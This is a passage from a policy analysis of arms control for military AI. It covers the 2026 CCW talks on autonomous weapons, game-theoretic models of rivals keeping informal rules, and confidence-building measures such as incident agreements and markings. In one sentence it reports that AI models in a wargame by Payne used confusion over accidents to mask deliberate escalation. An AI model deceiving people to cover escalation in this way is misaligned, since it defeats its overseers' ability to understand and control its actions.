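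An outside test, such as jamming a drone's radio link to see whether it still attacks, would not show whether the drone fits the September description. The drone would still attack if its operator had chosen the target before losing contact, and the description excludes that kind of attack.

Supporters of a treaty answer that much of the law of war has no inspectors. States banned expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995 without any. This answer works for weapons that would give a cheating state little advantage. When cheating offers a larger advantage, a state may secretly break the ban, as the Soviet Union did by running an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. How well an unverified ban on autonomous weapons would hold therefore depends on how much a state would gain by cheating, which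 is the subject of premise 3.

A better answer is to regulate use and collect evidence of it. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed in 2013 that states keep a record of each attack, showing what the operator saw and ordered. The state would deposit a cryptographic code computed from the record, so that any later change to the record could be detected. If another government raised a suspicion about an attack, the state could disclose that record and nothing else. This lowers *d* in the scale above. But an accused state could still refuse to disclose the record, and a record that an officer pressed "approve" would not show whether the officer had thought about the decision. Premise 2 therefore counts strongly against a ban on owning autonomous weapons, but less strongly against rules on how forces use them.

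### Premise 3: the weapons are too useful

Autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces because they do not need a radio link and one operator can launch many of them. Governments that oppose a treaty also claim that these weapons have humanitarian benefits. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when forces use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

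The blinding-laser ban is the usual counterexample. The CCW's members adopted it in October 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in war, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. So the great powers have agreed to give up a weapon in advance, in this same forum and under its consensus practice.

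States gave up little by banning blinding lasers. A laser built to blind soldiers did little that other weapons could not do, and the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser range-finders and target markers. Autonomous weapons have more uses, and some have already reached the battlefield, so states can no longer ban the whole class before it is used.

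Anti-personnel mines are a harder test for the argument, because armies had relied on them for decades and more than 160 states still renounced them. But in 2025, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster-munition treaty. Apparently, states can give up a useful weapon and then want it back when they fear a neighbour.

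A treaty's prospects also depend on how much it asks states to give up. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behavior nobody can predict should require little sacrifice, since commanders do not want weapons that surprise them. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require more, because drones that hunt soldiers are what some armies now want most. The ICRC complained that even the ban on unpredictable weapons, which had broad support, did not make it into the experts' September text, although usefulness alone would predict progress on that ban and deadlock only on the other. Premise 3 holds for the class as a whole, but it cannot explain why the less demanding ban failed too, and some states seem to object to any new law, whatever it prohibits.

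### Premise 4: the states that matter will not consent

The talks in Geneva are the best evidence for this premise. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that experts met each year from 2014 to 2016, when the CCW's members set up the current group. Decisions are made by consensus, so a single state can block any of them.

The group's instructions slowly grew more specific. In 2021 the members told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The 2023 mandate, repeated in UN (2025), narrowed the task to drafting elements of an instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, then circulated a draft and revised it through thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.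 A year later, more than 70 countries supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Between those two dates, the members held an annual meeting that lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next sessions.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. They described the weapons and agreed that states should keep them under responsible human command and limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. They also agreed that states should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible, that states should guard against automation bias, and that responsibility for using the weapons cannot be transferred to a machine.

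In den Bosch called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript under the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans control such weapons. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

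Three proposals then competed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a protocol by 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

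On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to advance to negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. The margin somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution referred to "an instrument", and a government that hoped for a voluntary one could vote for that. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

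Russia blocked the agenda when the Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and the members never adopted one. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording after that.

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
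| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
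| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither remained by the end. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

日本時事新聞 describes the mandate in the final document the conference adopted. The experts are to produce a document by consensus, and the mandate leaves open what kind of document it will be. The document is to specify the principles and requirements of the law of war that apply to these weapons, and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members' meeting in 2028. Its report must recommend what legal form the document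 should take, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The members have therefore put off the question of legal status for two years, and will then have to settle it under the same consensus practice.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both views have some merit. The verb that Russia accepted, "elaborate", was already in the 2021 mandate, so five years of work changed nothing on that point. But in 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", and now it has to write the instrument itself.

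#### Is consensus the obstacle?

If the CCW decided by majority, its members would probably be negotiating a treaty now. Løvold concludes that serious states will have to go elsewhere. States have done this before. After the CCW produced only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside it, and 122 states signed one in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW refused a negotiating mandate in 2006, and that treaty was ready in about eighteen months.

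Smaller states can also use the consensus practice to block proposals that great powers support. In 2011 the United States backed a binding but weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions, and a group of smaller states stopped it because they thought it would undermine the ban they already had. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise block a weak voluntary text in 2028.

The CCW's procedure explains why it has not opened negotiations, but not why the United States and Russia object. Negotiating in another forum would leave both outside the treaty. Neither they nor China joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The case for a treaty therefore depends on whether it can do any good without them.

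Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the treaty has had some influence on countries that have not joined. The United States, one of those countries, announced in 2014 that it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. But this influence was easy to reverse. One president cancelled the policy in 2020, the next restored it in 2022, and in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine, having sent cluster munitions the year before.

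These precedents apply better to some dangers than to others. A treaty among willing states could restrain most of the world's armies, make the weapons harder to buy and stigmatize their use, which matters to anyone mainly concerned with protecting civilians. It could do little about a collision between two navies' autonomous vessels in the South China Sea if neither government had joined. Premise 4 is therefore close to decisive for Ruhl's strategic risks for now, at least for the United States and Russia. China's position is less settled because it abstained. For harm to civilians, the premise shows only that a treaty would start out incomplete, as the landmine ban did.

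Even the strategic version of the argument describes only present policy, which can change when governments do. The United States, for example, joined the blinding-laser protocol fourteen years after its adoption. But a treaty that depends on a change of government in both Washington and Moscow could take a long time.

### Premise 5: the law will not fit the technology

The American working paper gave two practical reasons for preferring a non-binding document. States could revise it as technology and military practice change, and they could apply it without waiting for ratification. Recent advances in AI support the first reason. A rule based on Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 premise that AI cannot understand broad guidance would already be out of date.

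A treaty does not have to rest on such assumptions. The blinding-laser protocol concerns a laser's intended effect on the eye, so it applies to designs that nobody had thought of in 1995. A duty to keep a human in control of each attack would likewise apply whether the machine runs on hand-written rules or a language model. The experts' description of autonomous weapons does not depend on the underlying technology either. Members can also amend a CCW protocol, as they did in 1996 with the one on mines.

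General wording leaves more room for argument about each new case, and amending a treaty is slow. The 1996 changes came sixteen years after the original text and bind only the states that accepted them, and the CCW has adopted no new protocol since 2003. Despite these disadvantages, the claim that an informal text would be quicker looks doubtful here. The American plan would have produced a first version at the end of 2029. Schialer's plan would have produced a draft protocol in 2028, and the seven countries wanted theirs in 2027. Ratification would have added time, though the blinding-laser protocol entered into force less than three years after its adoption.

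Waiting also makes it harder to agree on law, because armies that have bought a weapon and trained around it have more to lose from a ban. Premise 5 is a sound objection to detailed technical rules but a weak one to general rules about what humans must decide.

### Which premises also count against informal agreements

The first three of the five premises concern limits on weapons and would apply whether or not the limits were legally binding. Only the last two are about legal force.

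| Premise | How well it survives | Against informal limits on weapons | Against informal rules of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Poorly, since the text of September 2026 | Yes, though a vague promise is easier to live with than a vague law | Somewhat, because the rules must say which craft they cover |
| 2. Verification | Well against bans on possession, less well against rules on use | Yes, fully | Little, because the other side is usually present when a crew breaks them |
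| 3. Usefulness | Well for the whole class, poorly for narrow bans | Yes | Hardly, because nobody gives up a weapon |
| 4. Consent | Well for the United States and Russia, for now | Less, since the United States favours a voluntary text | Less, for the same reason |
| 5. Change | Only against detailed technical rules | Less, if states really do revise the text | Less, on the same condition |

The condition in the last row matters. Governments could easily revise the 2014 US–China memorandum to close its apparent gap on uncrewed vessels, but only if they wanted to.

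States may not agree to informal texts either. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, which leaves little to agree on even in a voluntary document. The largest powers have not always signed the documents from the REAIM summits, even though signing creates no legal duty.

The verification argument causes the most trouble for defenders of the informal approach, because many of them use it to reject a treaty and it also applies to informal commitments. Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but nobody can check from outside whether China or the United States does this. If the lack of verification is enough to rule out a treaty limiting autonomy, it should also rule out that statement, or at least lower what anyone expects from it. A defender who accepts the statement has conceded that a limit can be worth having even if it can't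 be verified, and supporters of a treaty can argue the same.

The argument is stronger when it favours rules of conduct over limits on weapons. But that is no reason to keep the rules informal, since the Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules of conduct and is binding. A similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft would avoid most of the difficulty with the first three premises. Whether it met the fourth would depend on the few governments whose forces encounter one another, and the other members of the CCW would have no veto.

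## Why rivals might keep to rules that nobody enforces

No court will penalize a navy for breaking an informal rule about encounters at sea, and the same is mostly true of breaking a treaty. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but governments have to enforce their agreements themselves. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, therefore thought it misleading to call any international agreement "binding". An agreement between rivals lasts only while each government expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether a rule for military AI could meet that condition depends mainly on what a government gains by breaking the rule while its rival keeps it.

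### When reassurance is enough

Suppose two rival navies, A and B, operate autonomous vessels in the same waters. Both have announced that their vessels will keep well clear of the other's ships. Each must decide whether to program its vessels that way, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows both navies' scores for each outcome, with A's first. The scores are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

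| Illustration: an assurance game | B follows the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives several reasons why he might expect that: another hunter may misunderstand the situation, lack self-control or distrust a third. Voicing this worry makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to leave first.

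Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will follow the rule. If A follows it, A's expected score is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If A breaks it, A's expected score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A does better by following the rule when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is greater than one half. If *p* is 40%, A will break the rule (2.4 against 2.2), even though it would prefer that both navies kept it. If *p* is 60%, A will follow it (2.8 against 2.6).

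Notifications and observers can change that estimate. Suppose A starts at 40%, and B then gives advance notice of an exercise with its autonomous vessels. If a navy that means to keep the rule would give such notice 90% of the time, and one that means to break it only 40% of the time, then by Bayes' rule A's estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 60%, which is enough to change A's best choice without any inspector or penalty.

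But if a government that plans to break the rule would give notice just as readily, the estimate stays at 40%. A notification therefore reassures only if giving it is awkward for such a government, for instance because the other side can compare the announced route with the one the vessels take.

The threshold also depends on how much a navy loses if it wrongly trusts the other. If the navy that follows the rule alone scores −2 instead of 1, because it loses a warship, it needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will follow the rule too. Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation drives rivalry more strongly than anything else. States that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does.

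CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that the United States and China are badly placed in this respect. In a naval war fought with missiles, a smaller fleet that fires first may outnumber its opponent within minutes. The two countries could need far more reassurance to keep a rule in the Taiwan Strait than in less tense waters.

### When breaking the rule pays anyway

Now change the scores.

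| Illustration: a prisoner's dilemma | B follows the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to follow a rule. If B follows it, A gets a payoff of 5 by breaking it and 3 by following it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by following it. A therefore does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B, although both would be better off if both followed the rule than if both broke it. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other.

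Reassurance is useless here because A's expected gain from breaking the rule is 1 + *p*, which grows as A becomes surer that B will comply. A would learn from notifications only that B is easy to exploit.

Cooperation can still survive if the two sides meet repeatedly, as Jervis notes and Oye (1985) discusses at greater length in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Suppose each navy follows the rule until the other breaks it, and then never follows it again. Keeping the rule brings 3 in every round, while breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every round after that. If a government values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the rule is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Keeping it is better when *d* is greater than one half. If the breach goes unnoticed for a round, the government that broke the rule gets 5 twice, and *d* must exceed about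 0.71 for keeping it to be better. Hidden breaches therefore make cooperation harder, which is a problem for any rule about software because breaches are hard to detect.

No government can guarantee that it will keep caring about the future. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. Lipson observes that governments care least about the future when war is near, so agreements are weakest just when governments most need them.

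### Which game military AI resembles

Accidental encounters between autonomous vessels or aircraft look most like an assurance game, because neither side gains from a collision that nobody ordered. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre compare declaring a rule for such encounters to announcing that one will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. Breaches of such a rule would also be easy to see.

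The best rules, in their view, are self-enforcing, because breaking them hurts the side that breaks them. The law of war has a few such rules. An army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death, and an army that fakes surrender teaches them to ignore white flags.

Submarines show how such a rule can fail. For centuries, prize law had governed how warships stopped merchant ships, seized cargo and provided for the safety of crews. A submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to attack. Governments tried to regulate submarines in the early twentieth century, but the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War. Autonomous vessels might also change the incentives to follow existing rules. A duty to answer radio calls, for example, is a small burden for a crewed frigate but would reveal a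 drone built to stay silent.

Some dangerous encounters are deliberate, as when a navy tries to drive a rival out of disputed waters. These are closer to the game of chicken, which Oye describes as two drivers heading straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A driver who obviously cannot steer has an advantage, and a navy might see the same advantage in a vessel that obviously cannot receive new orders.

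The pressure to take humans out of combat decisions resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains an advantage by automating, no matter what the enemy does. Horowitz and Scharre quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Advance notice of exercises does not remove this incentive to automate.

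Whether rivals would test their weapons fully may depend on whether they are at war. In peacetime, a military loses more from a weapon that fails than from one that arrives a few months late, so rivals would probably both test fully if each believed that the other was doing so. In wartime, a few months may decide a campaign, so skipping tests can be the better choice whatever the enemy does. Even in peacetime, cooperation in this assurance game is hard to achieve, because test records are hidden and neither side has much reason to revise its estimate of whether the other is testing fully.

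Human control over nuclear launch may not require cooperation between states. Oye uses the term "harmony" for cases where states already produce the good result by pursuing their own interests. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a government with its own reasons for wanting people to control its nuclear weapons can adopt the rule without first checking on its rivals.

The exception is a government that fears a strike on its leaders and wants retaliation to follow automatically. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose. A government in that position has a real reason to keep such a system, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that giving it up might make the state quicker to strike first or to launch on a false alarm.

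Governments also have to guess whether a rival would gain by breaking a rule, because they cannot see the rival's incentives. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue that a non-binding text is enough for problems of pure coordination, where nobody gains by deviating once everyone has settled on a rule. They add that states may prefer a treaty if they suspect they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does.

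Planners can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build. A defence ministry would make the same mistake if it considered what would happen if it or a rival automated, but not if neither did.

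Analysts can also make the opposite error of seeing these games in too many places, as Oye warns, citing fellow political scientist Harrison Wagner. States may keep a rule because it did not require them to change their behavior. They may also fight simply because they want incompatible things, in which case reassurance will not help.

### What informality adds

All of this could also hold for formal rules, so the case for non-binding ones rests on other advantages. Lipson found that governments choose informal agreements to move quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and stay free to revise or abandon what they have agreed. A treaty would have been too slow and too public to settle the Cuban missile crisis, so Kennedy and Khrushchev settled it through an exchange of letters and an understanding about American missiles in Turkey that was too sensitive to put on paper.

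Lipson also argues that governments avoid long, inflexible bargains when they cannot predict who will benefit. Cold War negotiators could write detailed missile treaties because missiles took years to build and each side could watch the other building them, but AI changes too quickly for that kind of treaty.

Softness can also be a matter of degree. Guzman and Meyer call a text soft if it is not binding. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose 2000 work they cite, use the term more broadly and also count a binding treaty with vague duties and no tribunal as fairly soft. On this view, governments can choose how much precision, obligation and outside judgment to accept. Softer terms are easier to agree on and require states to give up less sovereignty. They also give states time to learn how a new technology works before committing themselves further.

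The argument about ratification is weaker than it sounds. Guzman and Meyer point out that few governments face a legislature that can independently block a treaty, and that even an American president can make some binding agreements without asking Congress. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took time because of the bargaining, which Horowitz and Scharre say began in 1967, five years before the signing. A treaty can also be flexible if it expires after five years or lets its members withdraw on notice, which Lipson himself lists among the ways that states cope with uncertainty. Fast-changing technology is a reason to make agreements short-term, whether or not they are binding.

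A more serious objection is that a promise gives little reassurance if a government loses little by breaking it. Guzman and Meyer think that breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation more than breaking an informal promise does, and that states therefore comply with treaties more. Suppose a government loses 2.5 points of reputation by breaking a treaty and 0.5 by breaking an informal promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the treaty would hold and the promise would fail, because a government does better by following the rules, whatever its rival does, only if it would lose more than 2 points by breaking them. In the assurance game, even a loss of 0.5 lowers the threshold from one half to one quarter. So informality does little harm where rivals mostly need reassurance, but a lot where they are tempted to cheat.

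Guzman and Meyer also explain that states might want the weaker penalty because a government's loss of reputation doesn't benefit its partner, whereas a company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party. If some breaches will happen anyway, making such penalties heavier leaves the two states worse off overall. This reasoning fits autonomous systems because a vessel may break a rule through an unintended fault. But the same leniency protects a government that breaks the rule on purpose and blames the software.

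A broken rule can be worse than no rule. In a crisis, a government may treat the other side's violation as a justification for escalating, according to CNAS's 2024 report.

### Channels as bargaining chips

Informal measures are easy to suspend, so governments can use them to send messages. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, observe that confidence-building measures require little trust at the start and that a state can revoke them to protest a competitor's behaviour. They see this flexibility as useful, but it also means that a state may cut off a channel when relations are at their worst, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

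According to CNAS's 2024 report, China treats military links this way, as a reward for friendlier American conduct rather than a tool for when relations are bad. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers some support for this view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao writes that the two governments had no official conversation about AI for more than two years after May 2024. Xiao thinks progress depends on the political climate, and recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Xiao also blames Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI industry as a threat.

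Both governments are acting rationally. If one side wants a hotline more than the other does, the other can demand something in return. This weakens the theory behind hotlines, which assumes that both sides value the channel for its own sake. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This modest arrangement may survive a quarrel better, if only because cancelling it would be a weak way to protest.

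### Small groups and single states

In a stag hunt, cooperation fails if even one player defects. If a rule works only when every state keeps it, and each of the other states has an independent 90% chance of doing so, a state that keeps the rule has a 90% chance of success with one partner. With seven partners, the chance falls to 48%, which is below the threshold in the assurance game.

Larger groups also find it harder to answer a breach in kind. Guzman and Meyer cite the 1909 treaty on the waters between Canada and the United States, which has lasted because each country knows the other would respond to a violation by committing one too. But if one small country cheats on a large environmental treaty, nobody expects every other member to stop complying. Two prominent states can also agree first and attract others later, as CNAS hopes in its 2024 report.

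However, small agreements cover only part of the problem, as Oye acknowledges. A rule between the United States and China does not apply to a Russian drone. The advantage of small numbers also does not favour informal agreements over formal ones. Two governments can sign either a treaty or a memorandum, and Guzman and Meyer note that the threat of retaliating in kind for a breach supports both equally well.

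A state can also have good reason to follow some rules alone. In the assurance table, following the rule becomes A's best choice whatever B does if the score for following it alone rises from 1 to more than 2. Careful testing often meets this condition, because a military that tests its weapons properly gets weapons that work, even if its rival doesn't test its own.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could declare a "shoot-second" policy, under which its autonomous ships would never fire first but would fire back if attacked. If every navy did this, no autonomous ship would start a fight. In its 2024 report, CNAS likewise suggests that the United States could usefully adopt rules for uncrewed systems even if China refuses to agree to them. But against missiles, a ship that waits for the other side to fire may not survive to fire back, and a government that believes this will not keep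 the policy for long.

A state can also disclose flaws in its systems on its own. Shoker and colleagues argue that if a state has already disclosed a flaw, others are more likely to believe it when it later blames an incident on that flaw. But the disclosure also shows an enemy where the system is weak. The state could also use the flaw as an excuse for a deliberate attack, much as the models in Payne's wargame used confusion over accidents to cover real escalation, though this would probably not work many times.

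### How often wars begin by accident

These measures would matter much less if accidents almost never caused wars. CNAS's 2024 report acknowledges that few major wars have started by accident, although it counts the Cuban missile crisis as a close call. It gives three reasons the United States and China may be at greater risk: they would disagree about who had the right to be in the waters where an incident happened, they lack the military links that Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War, and both have strong incentives to strike first.

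These are good reasons to think that an incident could spread, but not evidence that it would. The historical record suggests that leaders who do not want a war can usually avoid one after an accident. However, most of that record comes from a time when weapons were slower and a crew could explain what had happened. A measure that is easy to adopt may still be worth taking, but it would not address the main cause of war, which is governments' decisions to fight.

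CNAS's 2024 report acknowledges that confidence-building measures do not restrain a state that has decided to escalate. For example, it says they probably would not have stopped the Russian aircraft that interfered with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and then collided with it.

### Making a rival's AI more reliable

Helping a rival to test its AI systems better makes them less likely to fail by accident, but also more effective in war. Horowitz and Scharre raise this problem for every measure that spreads good testing practice and for shared civilian research on AI safety, since the knowledge is useful for almost any system. They say that governments would have to weigh the danger of unsafe enemy AI against the danger of effective enemy AI, but do not say which is greater.

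Whether a country wants a rival's military AI to work depends on who would suffer if it failed. If China's early-warning software mistook a satellite launch for an American missile, the United States could be the victim, so Americans have strong reason to want that software to work. The same is true of a Chinese vessel that patrols near American ships in peacetime. But if a Chinese drone missed its target in a war between the two countries, the United States would benefit.

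It is hard to help a rival make its early-warning systems safer without also helping it improve its targeting. Engineers who learn why their software misreads a satellite launch may use the same methods on targeting software. Horowitz and Scharre propose that states share how they organize their testing but keep the technical details to themselves. This would limit both the military benefit to a rival and the gain in safety, because a rival that knows only which office approves a test has not learned how to find the fault. Sharing looks most worthwhile for nuclear early warning, where a rival's mistake could be catastrophic for everyone, and least worthwhile for targeting software, where better testing would mainly make the rival more capable.

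## The measures proposed for military AI

Most proposals for military AI adapt tools that governments already use for ships, missiles and crises. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney 2020) made an early case for adapting confidence-building measures in this way. The proposals differ widely in how far one state could verify another's compliance. For example, a navy can watch how a rival's drone boat behaves, but not whether the rival keeps software out of its nuclear launch procedures.

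| Measure | Risk it targets | What outsiders can check | Main cost to the state that adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Collisions and misread encounters | How craft behave on the scene | Less freedom to harass a rival, and more predictable craft |
| Signals and markings | Doubt about what a craft is and who controls it | Whether the mark is there, but not whether it is true | A broadcast gives away the craft's position |
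| Closed areas | Unplanned encounters in tense places | The position of craft that sensors can find | It may look like giving up a territorial claim |
| Hotlines and incident notification | Misreading an accident as an attack | Whether the other side answers | Admitting a fault |
| Openness about test and evaluation | Rushed fielding of unreliable systems | Published procedures, but not whether anyone follows them | It may help a rival build better weapons |
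| Human control of nuclear launch | Accidental nuclear war | Almost nothing | Giving up automatic retaliation |
| Expert dialogues | Ignorance of how the other side thinks | Who attends and what they publish | Very little |
| Shared exercises | A slow or confused response to an incident | How the other side's players respond | Showing how officials would react |

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

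The International Autonomous Incidents Agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. Each government would build the rules into its software and share information about autonomous systems it planned to send into disputed areas. Officers from both militaries would meet to settle questions, and a hotline could connect them during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules in writing so that everyone knows what to expect, but do not think they have to be legally binding. Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-author in 2020, argued for a similar agreement in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

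The proposed measures are modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law. Captains at sea acted largely on their own, so they needed rules in advance about which ships they could attack and how to mark their own ships. A drone without a radio link is in much the same position, except that it cannot use judgment as a captain could when the rules do not fit.

Other navies could check compliance with such rules by watching the boats. If a rule requires uncrewed boats to stay at least 500 metres from crewed ships, radar shows whether a boat keeps that distance, regardless of whether a person or software is steering it.

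The United States and China already have agreements of this kind, including one on maritime consultation from 1998 and the 2014 memorandum on encounters, but dangerous incidents have continued. Horowitz and Scharre still find the agreements encouraging. They also cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who recommended confidence-building measures on military AI in February 2020 and gave the 1972 agreement as an example. One officer's article is weak evidence of Chinese policy. The continuing incidents also suggest that the two navies' unwillingness to follow rules is a bigger problem than a lack of rules.

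### What another state can check

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, worked the idea out clause by clause in a 2024 CNAS study. He looked five to fifteen years ahead and considered only American and Chinese forces at sea and in the air. His rules cover all uncrewed craft, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, as well as loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Nobody therefore has to determine whether a particular craft is autonomous before the rules apply to it.

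Governments that distrust each other will suspect violations wherever they cannot check compliance, even if none have happened. Shugart therefore recommends rules about things the other side can observe. The table arranges his two lists by subject.

| Subject | Probably checkable | Probably not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether some craft are armed, and with what, by looking at them | Whether a craft carries nuclear weapons |
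| Movement | Position, speed and altitude of the craft that sensors can see | The total number in an area, because small or stealthy craft can hide |
| Behaviour | How craft act in everyday encounters | What they would do if someone attacked them or came very close |
| Control | Nothing on the list | Whether a remote pilot or software is in charge |
| Identity | Markings, lights and broadcasts, which observers can compare with their own sensor data | Which state owns a craft, or whether a company is running it for a state |
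| Government response | Nothing on the list | How a state would react to the loss of a craft |

These lists count against some of the earlier proposals. A "shoot-second" policy, for instance, depends on programming that a rival could confirm only by provoking an armed drone. A rival may do so, and Shugart mentions the danger of "stimulative intelligence", forcing a craft to react to learn how its makers programmed it or how its operators were trained. Publishing the rules would give the rival some of this information without a provocation.

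Identifying a drone's owner is a bigger problem for an incidents agreement. Manufacturers sell the same drones to several countries, and the US Navy has hired a company, Saildrone, to run uncrewed boats in the Persian Gulf. A captain may therefore see a drone break a rule and not know which government to complain to.

According to the CNAS study, China tends to think that verification favours the stronger party, and some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused it to gain access to Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. Rules that a passing ship's crew can check avoid much of this dispute because they need no inspectors.

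### Markings and closed areas

A state could mark its autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast, so that others know they are dealing with a machine. But it would be hard to make others believe the mark. Horowitz and Scharre compare it with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The other pilot believes that signal because he can see the missiles, but an observer can't see whether a craft with an "autonomous" light is really autonomous. A navy could turn the light on to excuse an aggressive move, or leave it off to make a machine's action look like a human decision.

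Degrees of autonomy are also hard to express in a simple signal, since many craft switch between modes. Operators have sometimes caused accidents because they misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign crew would know much less about those systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

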